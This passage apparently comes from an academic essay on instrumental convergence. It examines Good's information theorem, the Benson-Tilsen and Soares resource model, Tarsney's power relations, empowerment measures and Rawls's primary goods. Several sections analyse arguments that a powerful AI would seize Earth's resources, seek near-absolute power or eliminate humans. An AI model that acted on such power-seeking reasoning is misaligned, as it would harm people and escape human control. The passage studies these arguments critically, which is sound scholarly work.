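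The critics seem right about Marian, if she wants a blue wall. A blue wall tomorrow would meet her goal even if she no longer cared about it then. The timing argument works much better for goals we want met only if we still have them. Someone who plans to have dessert tonight usually wants it only if she will still feel like it. Nothing has gone wrong if she loses her appetite, so she had no reason to protect it in the afternoon. An agent whose goals were all like this would have no instrumental reason to preserve any of them.

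Philosophers also disagree about what rationality requires. Some think it requires only coherence, so somebody who wants an end but refuses the necessary means can become coherent by giving up the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* explains that what it would be coherent to do can differ from what one has reason to do. Raz argues in *Instrumental Rationality* that having a goal does not itself provide a reason. Somebody who accepts these views may well doubt that rationality alone requires Marian to press the button.

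But an agent that ranks whole futures by its present utility function won't give up a goal merely because doing so would be coherent, since the future in which it keeps the goal scores higher. So the timing problem doesn't undermine the prediction for this kind of agent. However, the prediction doesn't follow from rationality alone, because we also have to assume that the agent ranks futures this way.

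### Information and intelligence

The best case for seeking knowledge is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of the best available choice. Suppose an agent can read a report before acting. Then

average, over possible reports, of the best expected utility given the report ≥ best expected utility without a report

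The proof uses the fact that the agent could always ignore the report and do what it would have done anyway. The agent changes its plan only when the report makes another act look better, so on average reading the report can't leave the agent worse off.

For example, suppose a farmer has to choose between wheat and rice, which give these utilities:

| | Dry year (60% likely) | Wet year (40% likely) |
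|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 10 | 2 |
| Rice | 3 | 9 |

Without a forecast, wheat has an expected utility of 6.8 and rice 5.4, so the farmer plants wheat. With a perfect forecast, the farmer can plant wheat in dry years and rice in wet ones, which gives

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6

A forecast that is right 80% of the time in both kinds of year gives 8.2. One that is right 55% of the time gives 6.8, the same as no forecast, because the farmer should plant wheat whatever it predicts.

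The theorem doesn't depend on any particular goal, so it comes closer than any other argument here to establishing a universal means. But it covers only free information. The 80% forecast adds 1.4, so the farmer should pay no more than that for it. A forecast that arrives after the planting season is worth nothing.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's other opportunities stay the same once it has the information. This may not be true when other agents react. Suppose two farmers know that one of their fields will flood, and each field is equally likely to be the one. The flooded field will yield nothing and the other will yield 16 tons. Each farmer's utility is the square root of his harvest, so that extra tons matter less the more he has. If they agree now to share, each will get 8 tons and a utility of about 2.8. If a free survey first announces which field will flood, the lucky farmer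 will refuse to share. Before the survey, each farmer therefore expects

0.5 × √16 + 0.5 × √0 = 2

Both should want to stop the survey. The economist Jack Hirshleifer analyzed this kind of loss in 1971. Reading the survey in secret would avoid the problem, but a neighbor who suspects you have read it may still refuse to share.

In a case that Gallow calls Pay for Ignorance, an agent gives up nearly everything to avoid learning something. Sia wants only paperclips. Yesterday somebody studied her program and predicted whether she would hand over one paperclip today. If the prediction was that she would, he gave her 100 paperclips in advance. He is never wrong. If she learns what he predicted, handing over a paperclip will look like a pure loss, so she will refuse, and he will have foreseen this and given her nothing. If she doesn't learn it, she will hand the paperclip over, assuming that she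 chooses whichever act she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. She can foresee all this, so she pays 90 paperclips to stay ignorant and ends up with

100 − 90 − 1 = 9

This is still better than having nothing. But if she could commit in advance, she would plan to hand over one paperclip whatever she learned and keep 99. She would then have no reason to give anything up to stay ignorant. Knowledge harms her only because she can't trust herself to act on it as she now wants to.

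The argument for cognitive enhancement resembles the one for information. Better reasoning lets an agent make better use of what it already knows, and the agent can usually ignore its new ideas if it prefers the old ones. But reasoning takes time, and improving it takes additional time. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) reports that language models' growing ability to evaluate themselves has made self-improvement increasingly feasible, which should make it worthwhile for more goals. It still doesn't help an agent that already achieves its goal as well as possible. Becoming smarter would probably help Omohundro's chess robot win more games, but not a program that already plays perfect tic-tac-toe.

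An agent also needs some reason to trust its improved self. If the improvement might change its goals, its better plans could serve something it doesn't now want.

### Resources and technology

Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the argument for resources into mathematical form. In their model:

- The universe consists of separate regions, each of which is in some state.
- At each step, the agent acts in every region, and what it can do there depends on the resources it assigns to that region.
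- Its actions can consume resources or produce more of them.
- It assigns a utility to the final state of each region, adds these up, and follows a plan with the highest possible total.

An agent is *indifferent* to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state of that region. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in a region that may need resources to start but causes no permanent loss of resources. For example, solar panels take energy to build but later replace that energy.

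Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from this one. Suppose that a cheap lunch in this region would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere worth more than u, and that the agent can spare what it needs to begin. The main theorem says that an agent indifferent to the region will then take resources from it in every optimal plan. If the agent does care about the region, but the best and worst states of the region differ in utility by at most Δ, the same is true as long as

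utility elsewhere with the region's resources > u + Δ

Suppose a machine can make 3 paperclips in its workshop, or 8 if it covers a nearby meadow with solar panels, and each paperclip is worth 1 to it. If the machine is indifferent to the meadow, it will build the panels. It will still build them if the meadow's states differ in utility by at most 4, because 8 is more than 3 + 4. But if an untouched meadow is worth 6 more to the machine than a covered one, it will leave the meadow alone, because 3 + 6 is more than 8.

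Even when the extra resources have no use, there is still an optimal plan that takes them, provided that a cheap lunch is available, because taking them neither helps nor hurts the agent. So the agent's indifference doesn't guarantee that it will leave a region alone.

An agent that cares about a region may be no better for the people who live there than one that doesn't. In a toy model called the Bit Universe, each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit, turning it into an X, to get one unit of energy, and can use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose one region reads 1, 0, 1 and another reads 0, 0, 0. If the agent cares only about the second, it burns all of the first and changes the second to 1, 1, 1. If it cares equally about both, it burns two of the four 0s and turns the other two into 1s. Either way, anyone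 who liked the pattern 1, 0, 1 loses it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that plentiful resources elsewhere would not give a powerful machine a reason to leave humanity alone, because it could take resources from both places. Even with richer asteroids available, it would have no reason to leave the Earth untouched unless taking the Earth's resources would use up more than it gained. They doubt that it would, since each square meter of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. Similarly, an agent in their model trades with humans only as long as trade brings in more than taking things by force.

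These conclusions depend on several simplifications. The agent knows the result of every plan and always finds the best one, so it is never uncertain or short of time to think. It also stands outside the world it acts on, which is why the model handles self-preservation and intelligence only crudely. For example, the model represents death as losing every action that has an effect. The model also assumes that extra resources can only add to what the agent can do, which isn't true for a monk who has vowed to live in poverty or for anyone whose wealth would attract thieves.

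The most important simplification for comparison with Gallow is that only the final state counts, so it doesn't matter how long the agent takes to reach it. In Gallow's milk example, any time Sia spends gathering resources counts against her. Both results can be correct because they concern different goals.

Even fetching milk can justify a little preparation. If the walk takes 30 minutes, and Sia could spend 5 minutes repairing a bicycle that would shorten the trip to 12, she should repair it and deliver the milk in 17. But she shouldn't spend a month designing a faster vehicle. Technology is worth developing if, before the goal is due, it saves more time or resources than its development uses, so the later the deadline, the more technology an agent has reason to develop. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model technology as another resource, which lets the agent convert some resources into others.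 With no deadline, such an investment has unlimited time to return more than the agent put in.

They acknowledge that their proofs are simple, and anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The theorems are useful mainly because they spell out the assumptions. They show that an agent could leave resources alone either because it has no better use for them or because it cares enough about where they come from.

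### Promoting a goal with extreme resources

A remaining objection is that having a use for some resources doesn't give an agent a reason to seek extreme amounts. Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's argument in three steps:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals.
2. For almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have, acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes that goal.
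3. So almost any such agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

Sharadin accepts the first step and questions the second, though he admits that the second is intuitive. An agent can use energy for almost anything, and can trade any surplus for whatever else it needs. But if the conclusion were true, it might justify not building such machines, or building a bunker. He doesn't think we should base decisions like these on intuitions about what promotes what, so he argues that we need an account of what promoting a goal is.

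Under his comparative version of the probabilistic account, the second step is incomplete until we specify what the agent would do instead, and having extreme resources isn't always better than having moderate ones.

The other main family of accounts is "fit-based". Roughly, an act promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. Sharadin argues that this doesn't support the second step either. If your goal is for paperclips to exist, a world with a warehouse full of steel but no paperclips doesn't fit that goal noticeably better than a world without the warehouse. The steel is useful because of what you could do with it later, and a theory based only on fit may not count acquiring it as progress.

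He adds that if agents do have such reasons, they are probably very weak, possibly as weak as a reason can be.

The best reply is that a prediction doesn't require a theory of promotion. An agent that maximizes expected utility compares each plan with all the others, so it already makes the comparison that Sharadin asks for. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this explicit in their theorem, where they compare taking a region's resources with every plan that leaves them alone. A weak reason can also decide what an agent does if nothing outweighs it, so a machine that is indifferent to the meadow will cover it even for one extra paperclip.

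The same reply can answer the point about moderate amounts, but only for some goals. If an agent always prefers more paperclips, an extreme amount of steel is better than any moderate amount, provided the agent can turn the extra steel into paperclips without sacrificing anything else it values. If it wants exactly 100 paperclips, a little steel may be enough. More would only make success slightly more certain, for instance by letting the agent get spare machines in case one breaks. Sharadin's objection is therefore strongest for goals that an agent can fully achieve with modest means. We can't find out how many agents have such goals by analyzing the word "promote".

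### Conditions and exceptions

| Means | When it is worth pursuing | An exception |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The goal still needs work that nobody else would do as well, and protection costs less than it adds | A robot that has delivered its only coffee, or has a better successor |
| Keeping one's goals | The agent judges the future by its present goals, and others don't reward it for changing them | A machine that must change its goal before anyone will lend to it |
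| Information | It adds more than it costs, and nobody reacts badly to the agent's having it | A flood survey that prevents two farmers from sharing their harvests |
| Cognitive enhancement | A better plan exists, and finding it is worth the time and the risk to the agent's goals | A program that already plays perfect tic-tac-toe |
| Technology | It saves more than it costs before the goal is due | A new vehicle that would take a month to design, when somebody wants milk now |
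| Resources | More of them allow a better result, and the agent doesn't care too much about what taking them would damage | A monk who has vowed to live in poverty |

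## Whether power or open options is the single means behind the list

The means on the list have different conditions, but they may all be useful for the same reason. An agent that is alive, well informed and rich can do more than one that isn't. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* suggests that many, perhaps all, of the proposed means are forms of power or ways of getting it. If all of them are, power could replace the list as the single means.

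How informative this is depends on what "power" means. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote an influential analysis of the danger from power-seeking AI, says that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". Gallow's objection applies here, because power defined as the ability to pursue your own ends is valuable in the same trivial sense as birthday candles that cost you nothing. What counts as power also changes with the goal. For example, giving away an inheritance would increase the power of a monk who has vowed poverty but reduce the power of a gold collector.

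Power could instead mean having more options, whatever you want to do with them. Gallow thinks it is less clear that power in this sense is always worth having. More options take longer to compare, and it can be sensible to prefer a short list that someone else has made. An agent with more options than its neighbors may also have to deal with their resentment. On this definition, the claim that power is useful for most goals could be false, so it needs an argument.

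### Option sets

Tarsney's argument uses decision trees, which are branching diagrams of choices and chance events in which every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might face, which can include tossing a coin, and so determines the probability of each outcome. The option set of a position in the tree is the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about from there.

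Suppose you will get a piano, a boat or a bicycle. We can draw every probability distribution over these prizes as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for the certainty of one prize, and the center for an equal chance of all three. If you can choose between the piano and the boat, your option set is one edge of the triangle, because you can take either prize for certain or toss a coin, fair or biased, to decide between them. If your only option is a fair draw among the three prizes, your option set is the single point at the center.

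Roughly, an agent has more power if its option set is wider. This definition doesn't mention the agent's goals, so it avoids Gallow's objection. Tarsney then asks which positions an agent with a randomly drawn goal would choose. The agent maximizes expected utility, breaks ties at random and is sure that its goal won't change. Its utility function can come from any probability distribution that meets three conditions:

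- Swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is.
- Every range of possible utilities has some chance of containing the agent's.
- There is no chance that the agent likes all outcomes equally.

These conditions assume less than Gallow's, since the agent's liking for one outcome can depend on its liking for another. Unlike Turner's model, they also allow goals that aren't sums of rewards over time.

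A ranking of positions is *weakly* convergent if, for every such distribution, an agent choosing between two positions is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the other. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

### Four ways of having more power

The simplest way to have more power is to keep every option you had and gain another. Tarsney's first power relation, inclusion, holds when one option set contains the whole of another. He proves that inclusion is strictly convergent but not absolutely convergent. Suppose you can choose from either a menu with the piano and the boat or a menu with all three prizes. If you like the bicycle best, which happens a third of the time, you need the longer menu. Otherwise both menus let you have your favorite, so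 you pick a menu at random. You therefore choose the longer one with probability

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

The general proof has the same structure. If the larger option set contains a distribution that the smaller one lacks, some goal favors that distribution over everything in the smaller set. Slightly different goals also favor it, so a randomly drawn goal has some chance of favoring it. For every other goal, the larger set is at least as good.

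To get absolute convergence, Tarsney requires the larger option set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. He calls this relation interiority, because the smaller set then lies in the interior of the larger one. Suppose you can either enter the fair draw or enter a draw in which you pick one prize to have a 1/2 chance and the others have 1/4 each. If your utilities are 1 for the piano, 0.6 for the boat and 0.2 for the bicycle, then

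EU(fair draw) = (1 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.6

EU(adjustable draw) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.6 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.7

Anyone who doesn't like all three prizes equally will prefer the adjustable draw, because it lets them move probability from prizes they like less to one they like more. Tarsney's proof of the general case also works by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

Interiority is a very strict condition. If you can already guarantee the piano, or even just rule out the bicycle, your option set touches the edge of the triangle, so no other option set can surround it. Tarsney's absolute result therefore applies only to agents that can't yet rule out any outcome.

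Both relations also fail to rank many positions that seem easy to rank. A choice between a boat and a bicycle seems to give you more power than being handed a piano, although neither option set contains the other. Tarsney therefore defines a relation called permuted inclusion, which allows us to relabel the outcomes before we compare the sets. If we swap "piano" and "boat", the smaller set fits inside the larger one.

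It turns out to be only weakly convergent. Relabeling can't make a position more or less likely to be chosen, because the distribution of goals treats all outcomes alike, and adding options to the relabeled position can't make it worse. But the added options may make no difference. In Tarsney's example, an agent can go up or down:

| | Piano | Boat | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
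| Down, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down leads to more options. Its first option is the relabeled version of going up, and its second is extra. But an agent that prefers the piano to the boat will go up, and one that prefers the boat will go down, so the two choices are equally likely. Only agents that prefer the boat have any use for the second option, and they would have gone down even without it.

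The last relation, permuted interiority, holds when the relabeled smaller set lies in the interior of the larger one. Tarsney proves that it is strictly but not absolutely convergent. Suppose one draw gives you a 60% chance of the piano and a 20% chance of each other prize. A second draw gives you a 60% chance of the boat and a 20% chance of each other prize, but also lets you move up to ten percentage points from any prize to any other. If you much prefer the piano to the boat, you will choose the first draw. If you like them about equally, you will choose the second because you can adjust its odds. When utilities are independent and equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, you will prefer the second draw with probability 7/12.

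These proofs are fairly simple, and Tarsney acknowledges that the first two results may look too trivial to be interesting. But they imply that agents will sometimes give something up or take risks to gain power. For example, if the agent with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 tries to enter the adjustable draw and has a probability p of ending up with the bicycle instead, the attempt is worth (1 − p) × 0.7 + p × 0.2. This is more than the 0.6 from the fair draw as long as p is below 20%. Any agent that isn't indifferent among the prizes would accept some risk, though how much depends on its goal.

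### How the items on the list fit

Tarsney argues that survival, information and resources all widen an agent's option set. An agent that no longer exists can't influence anything, so death leaves only one distribution over outcomes. If the agent could have produced the same distribution by staying alive and doing nothing, survival gives it that one option and usually others.

A coffee robot that survives can't always match the result of being scrapped by standing still. If its owner would use its parts to build a better model, the robot's survival prevents that outcome. So neither the options open if it survives nor those open if it is scrapped include all of the others.

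Information fits the open-options account better. In the case of the unlabelled bottles of penicillin and water, your sister had a 0.6 chance of living whichever you picked. If you test the bottles first, you can give her any chance from 0.3 to 0.9, using a suitably weighted coin for the values in between. This range extends both above and below 0.6, the only probability available before, which is why both you and the enemy gain from the test.

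Tarsney applies the same reasoning, which is close to Good's, to free information in general and to cognitive improvements that let an agent learn more from the evidence it already has. As with the flood survey, the argument fails if other agents react, because their reaction may rule out an outcome such as sharing the harvest.

Tarsney considers the connection with resources more tenuous. Money, energy and computing power widen an agent's option set "in every direction" only if they help with every possible end, which he admits is quite an idealization. Getting resources also takes time and closes off alternatives. He thinks a real agent will rarely, if ever, face options that inclusion or interiority can rank, because nearly every act rules out something another act would have allowed.

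Keeping one's goals doesn't fit the idea directly, because Tarsney's agents are certain that their goals won't change. But we could extend the idea by counting only what an agent can bring about through its present choices and the choices its future self would make. In Gallow's case of the prizes a and b, Sia then has the larger option set if she keeps her desires, provided she cares only about the prize.

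All these means can therefore widen an option set, but they add different options. Knowing what is in the bottles lets you affect whether your sister lives, but it won't get you a piano. To treat power as a single quantity that both knowledge and money supply, we would need a way to compare option sets when each has options the other lacks.

### No complete ranking

Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions can both do this and be convergent. His example works for three or more outcomes. With three, an agent chooses between two positions. Position I lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. Position J lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5 and leaves the other two at 1/5 each.

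Imagine an agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for each of the others. In position I it rules out the bad outcome and is sure to be satisfied. In position J it can do no better than raise one of the good outcomes to 3/5, which gives

3/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 0 = 4/5

An agent that is hard to please assigns a value of 1 to one outcome and 0 to the others. In position I, it can rule out only one of the outcomes it doesn't want, so it has a 1/2 chance of getting the one it does. In position J, its chance is 3/5.

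| Utilities | Position I | Position J |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The agent will almost certainly choose I if nearly all the goals we might draw resemble the first row, and J if nearly all resemble the second. Both distributions can meet Tarsney's three conditions, since he requires only that other goals have some chance, however small. A complete ranking must put I above J, put J above I or treat them as equal, and each of these would give the wrong prediction for some permitted distribution.

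Most agents fall between the two extremes. Suppose the best outcome has a utility of 1, the worst has 0 and the middle one has m. Position I is worth (1 + m)/2, and position J is worth 3/5 + m/5. The agent prefers I if m is above 1/3 and J if m is below it. If each outcome's utility is independent and equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, two thirds of agents prefer I.

We can still invent numerical measures of power. Tarsney considers one that takes the highest probability the agent could give each event and averages these probabilities. An event is any set of outcomes, such as "the piano or the boat", and there are eight, counting the impossible event and the certain one. The average is about 0.69 for position I and 0.65 for position J, so position I offers more power by this measure. But agents that are hard to please would still choose J.

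Turner's formula also gives every position a number, but only once we choose a distribution of goals. Tarsney's theorem shows that we can't avoid some choice of this kind, because a measure based purely on what the word "power" means will either leave some positions unranked or sometimes fail to predict which one an agent will choose. Power is therefore less useful as a single replacement for the list than it first seems. We can say that one agent has more power than another in clear cases, but in many others we first need to know something about what agents want.

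### Near-absolute power

The gaps in the ranking matter less when an agent has a chance of enormous power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with this ability can bring about any distribution over outcomes, so its option set contains every other option set, and no position could be better for any goal.

Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but an agent's expected utility changes gradually as its option set changes, so almost absolute power is almost as attractive. Suppose an agent could try to gain the ability to bring about any outcome with 99% probability, and that failing to gain it would lead to the agent's worst outcome. If its best outcome has a utility of 1 and its worst has 0, the ability is worth at least 0.99. An agent whose present prospects are worth 0.1 should try if its chance of success is above about 10%,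 while one whose prospects are worth 0.5 needs a chance of about 51%. An agent whose prospects are already worth 0.995, such as someone with a dollar who wants only a stick of gum, may have no reason to try.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting what future AI agents will do if they will have a good chance of near-absolute power. It may be of little use if they will live, as people do now, among many powerful agents, none of whom can hope for anything like absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is risky and rules out some attractive outcomes, such as a quiet private life.

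An agent can also have absolute power without having power over anybody. In one of Tarsney's examples, friends ordering a pizza all like mushrooms and green peppers, but each is so meek that they would accept any toppings somebody else suggested. Each friend could therefore bring about any possible order. Power becomes at least partly competitive once people want different things and won't defer to each other, because I can then be sure of getting my pizza only if you can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power for itself would also have reason to take it from others.

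### Caring about how an outcome comes about

Tarsney's absolute result, that nearly every agent chooses the adjustable draw, may seem to conflict with Gallow's proof that any available act, including the fair draw, is the best one for infinitely many goals.

Gallow's proof uses fine-grained outcomes, whereas Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes. To Tarsney's agents, a piano from the fair draw is the same as a piano from the adjustable one. An agent that cares which draw the piano came from might dislike having to pick a prize, and so choose the fair draw.

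When outcomes are finely distinguished, one act's option set can't contain another's. Interiority fails even after relabeling, because each act gives zero probability to the outcomes that only the other can produce. Permuted inclusion can still hold, but it guarantees only weak convergence.

Tarsney accepts that no goal could be absolutely convergent if agents might have arbitrarily strong feelings about their own acts. He thinks the weak and strict versions may still hold, because an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it. That reply assumes we know nothing about the agent, but if people deliberately train a system to dislike seeking power, aversion becomes more likely than attraction.

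### More choices and more power

Gallow finds a similar tendency even with fine outcomes. In a game he calls Take or Wait, Sia is offered a different prize each day. She can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose she knows what the five prizes are. Her liking for each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, so each prize has a 1/5 chance of being her favorite. She takes the first prize only if it is her favorite, so she has a 4/5 chance of waiting on the first day.

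This is consistent with Gallow's result that, given any two plans, she is equally likely to prefer either one, because she takes the first prize only if she prefers it to all four others.

The advantage can shrink quickly if waiting lowers Sia's utility. Suppose her utility for each prize is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and waiting on the first day subtracts 0.2, however long she waits after that. She would then wait only about 60% of the time. If waiting subtracted more than 1, she would never wait.

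Gallow concludes that Sia will tend to favor acts that allow her more choices later. But an act can allow more choices without guaranteeing them or keeping her alive. In his Russian roulette case, Sia often plays, even though it may kill her, because surviving a round brings further choices.

The case also shows that counting future choices differs from measuring Tarsney's option sets. Suppose Sia cares only about whether she is alive or dead at the end. The safe option guarantees that she will be alive, and playing cannot, however many more choices it brings. Neither option set contains the other, even after relabeling. If she is equally likely to want either outcome, she will take the safe option half the time. She favors playing only if we also let her care about details such as the round in which she died.

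An agent might face a thousand choices that all lead to the same result, in which case its option set would contain only one distribution.

Gallow uses the distinction to question predictions about superintelligent machines, such as the claim that Sia would eliminate humans because they could threaten her existence and so limit her future choices. Other agents who think and plan tend to force decisions on us, so a future without people might contain fewer choices for her.

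### Counting options

Economists had already studied how to rank sets of options when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, start from three plausible axioms. If we call a set of available options a menu, the axioms are:

- All menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
- A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
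- If we add the same new option to two menus, their order doesn't change.

Pattanaik and Xu prove that anyone who accepts these axioms, and whose ranking never runs in a circle, must rank menus by counting their options. By the first axiom, a piano alone offers as much freedom as a boat alone. By the third, a piano and a bicycle then offer as much as a boat and a bicycle. Repeating this reasoning shows that all menus of the same size offer equal freedom. The second axiom makes two options better than one, and the third extends this to larger menus.

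They themselves call the principle naive. Amartya Sen objected to the first axiom, arguing that someone who can only hop home from the office on one leg seems less free than someone who can only walk. Counting options also treats similar ones as entirely different, which is the problem that Dreamland and the colored lights raised for Turner's theorems.

Counting options works surprisingly well, though, for predicting what an agent with an unknown goal will choose. Sen's objection relies on our knowing that people would rather walk than hop, and we have no such knowledge about this agent. If it chooses between a menu of three prizes and a menu of two others, its favorite will be on the longer menu three times in five. In general, if every option leads to a different outcome for certain, the agent is more likely to choose the longer of two menus.

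This ranking is complete, which may seem surprising after Tarsney's theorem. Each option on a menu leads to its result with certainty, so we can always relabel a shorter menu to fit inside a longer one. But positions I and J both leave something to chance, and neither fits inside the other under any relabeling. Uncertainty about results therefore prevents a complete ranking, provided we have already agreed on which outcomes count as different.

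In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu try to improve on counting by leaving out options that make no difference. An option is essential if removing it would reduce the freedom the menu offers. One test is whether the option would be best according to at least one preference we consider relevant. To compare two menus, they pool the options, find the essential ones and count how many come from each menu. If every option is always essential, this amounts to Pattanaik and Xu's rule.

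The improved rule can go round in a circle. Their example uses letters, but we can imagine three old cars, two boats and one new car. Suppose nobody would choose an old car if the new one were available, and all the options are otherwise essential. Then:

- The three old cars beat the two boats by three to two.
- The two boats beat the new car by two to one.
- The new car beats the three old cars by one to nothing.

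Puppe and Xu show that their rule avoids such circles only in very restricted circumstances. They take this as a sign that a good ranking needs more information, such as how similar the options are or how strongly people prefer some to others.

### Influence and achieving goals

Counting has no obvious way to deal with options whose results are uncertain. A measure from information theory does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, compare an agent's actions to messages that it sends through the world to its own senses. If different actions lead to clearly different observations, the agent can send many messages. If all actions lead to the same observations, it can send none. They define empowerment as

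the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(actions; later observations)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much the observations reveal about the actions. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. When each action has a certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

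If we count only the robot's three end states (switched off, in a kitchen or in a library), it has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment in the hall, 1 bit in the corridor and none once it is off. Turner's formula ranks the hall, the corridor and being off in the same order when goals are drawn uniformly.

Klyubin and his coauthors looked for something that could guide an animal's behavior before it had specific drives. They noticed that the things different creatures seek often amount to having more options. More sugar gives a bacterium longer to move around and reproduce, a chimpanzee with higher status has more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. Players of the board game Othello do better, on average, when they have more possible moves.

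*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) calls empowerment a "universal" utility, meaning that its definition is the same for every agent and doesn't depend on a particular task. A utility can be universal in this sense without being useful for every goal. Empowerment also depends on how far ahead we look, since an object that the agent needs ten steps to reach and move adds nothing to its three-step empowerment.

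Empowerment also doesn't measure whether an influence matters. Klyubin and his coauthors point out in their earlier paper that if an animal in total darkness can produce a flash and see it, maximizing empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, whether or not the ability is useful in any ordinary sense.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this gap can be arbitrarily large. For example, an assistant might have to choose between two control panels for a person. One has three buttons, each of which does something different that the person might want. The other can display 1,024 patterns of colored lights and do nothing else. The first provides about 1.58 bits of empowerment and the second provides 10, so an assistant that maximizes the person's empowerment will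 choose the second panel, even if the person doesn't care about lights and it is worthless to them.

Ruiz-Serra and his coauthors contrast empowerment with a measure that Heitzig and Potham derived from axioms. For each goal on a list of goals a person might have, we estimate the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried. We then raise each probability to a power greater than 1, which favors reliable success, add the results, and take the logarithm. The panel of lights adds nothing to this measure because it achieves no goal on the list.

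But the measure depends on which goals are on the list, as Tarsney's positions I and J illustrate. Suppose we square each probability. If the goals are to get each of the three outcomes, the sums before taking logarithms are

I: 3 × (1/2)² = 0.75

J: 3 × (3/5)² = 1.08

If the goals are instead to avoid each of the three outcomes, the sums are

I: 3 × 1² = 3

J: 3 × (4/5)² = 1.92

Position J offers more power to achieve the first set of goals, and position I offers more power to achieve the second. Empowerment can be measured without a list of goals, and it is higher at I, at about 0.58 bits compared with 0.21 at J. But an agent that is hard to please will still prefer J, so empowerment doesn't help us predict its choice.

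The measures also disagree in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated random environments in which a person acts only once. They compared three measures: empowerment, the person's power to achieve goals, and how much an onlooker could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. Even when they excluded cases like the panel of lights, the three scores were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

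## Whether a shared list gives a shared ranking

If power can't replace the list of useful means, the list itself may be good enough. Agents with different goals might all want money, freedom and opportunity, and we could judge each agent's position by how much of these it has. John Rawls built his theory of justice on such a list, and philosophers and economists have argued ever since about how to add up the items.

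### Primary goods

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) calls the items on his list primary goods, meaning things a rational person wants whatever else they want. His list consists of rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect, which are roughly the features of a society that let its members feel their lives are worthwhile. Health and intelligence are primary goods too, but a society can't distribute them directly, so Rawls leaves them out when he compares people's shares.

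Rawls needs the list because he asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know general facts about the world but not their own class, talents or idea of a good life. A devout farmer and an ambitious lawyer would reason the same way there, since neither would know which of the two they were. Without the list, they would seem to have no basis for choosing, but with it they can try to secure things they will want in any case. They are in much the same position as Tarsney's agent with a randomly drawn goal, except that Rawls thinks they have no sound way of assigning probabilities.

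Rawls argues that they would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle, which allows inequalities in income, wealth and authority only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible. To apply this principle, we have to know who is worst off, and Rawls measures this by primary goods instead of happiness. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, imagines one man who is satisfied with water and soy flour and another who is desperate without old claret and plovers' eggs. By Rawls's measure, the two men are equally well off if they have the same income.

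### From what people want to what citizens need

The 1971 definition sounds like a factual claim about all rational people, and a monk who has vowed poverty seems to refute it. Rawls anticipated this objection and granted that some people may find, once the veil is lifted, that they don't want more of these goods. He replied that it is still sensible to ask for more from behind the veil, because nobody has to accept wealth they don't want, and having a liberty doesn't hurt someone who never uses it.

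Rawls later changed the basis of the list. In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), he admits that the original left unclear whether primary goods depend only on human psychology or also on a moral ideal of the person. He decides that they also depend on the ideal, which treats citizens as free and equal people with two "moral powers". These are a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good, which Sharadin explains as the ability to have, revise and pursue goals. Primary goods are what citizens need to develop and use these powers and to pursue their own goals within the limits of justice. Freedom of conscience is on the list because people need it to examine their beliefs, even if some never plan to.

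This makes the list easier to defend, but it is no longer evidence that certain means serve every goal. A fanatic who would happily give up the freedom to change his mind is a counterexample to the claim that everyone wants that freedom, but not to the claim that citizens need it, just as jurors need to hear the evidence even if some would rather go home. Predicting what an unknown agent will seek requires the original claim, which Rawls gave up.

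### Goods that favor some ways of life

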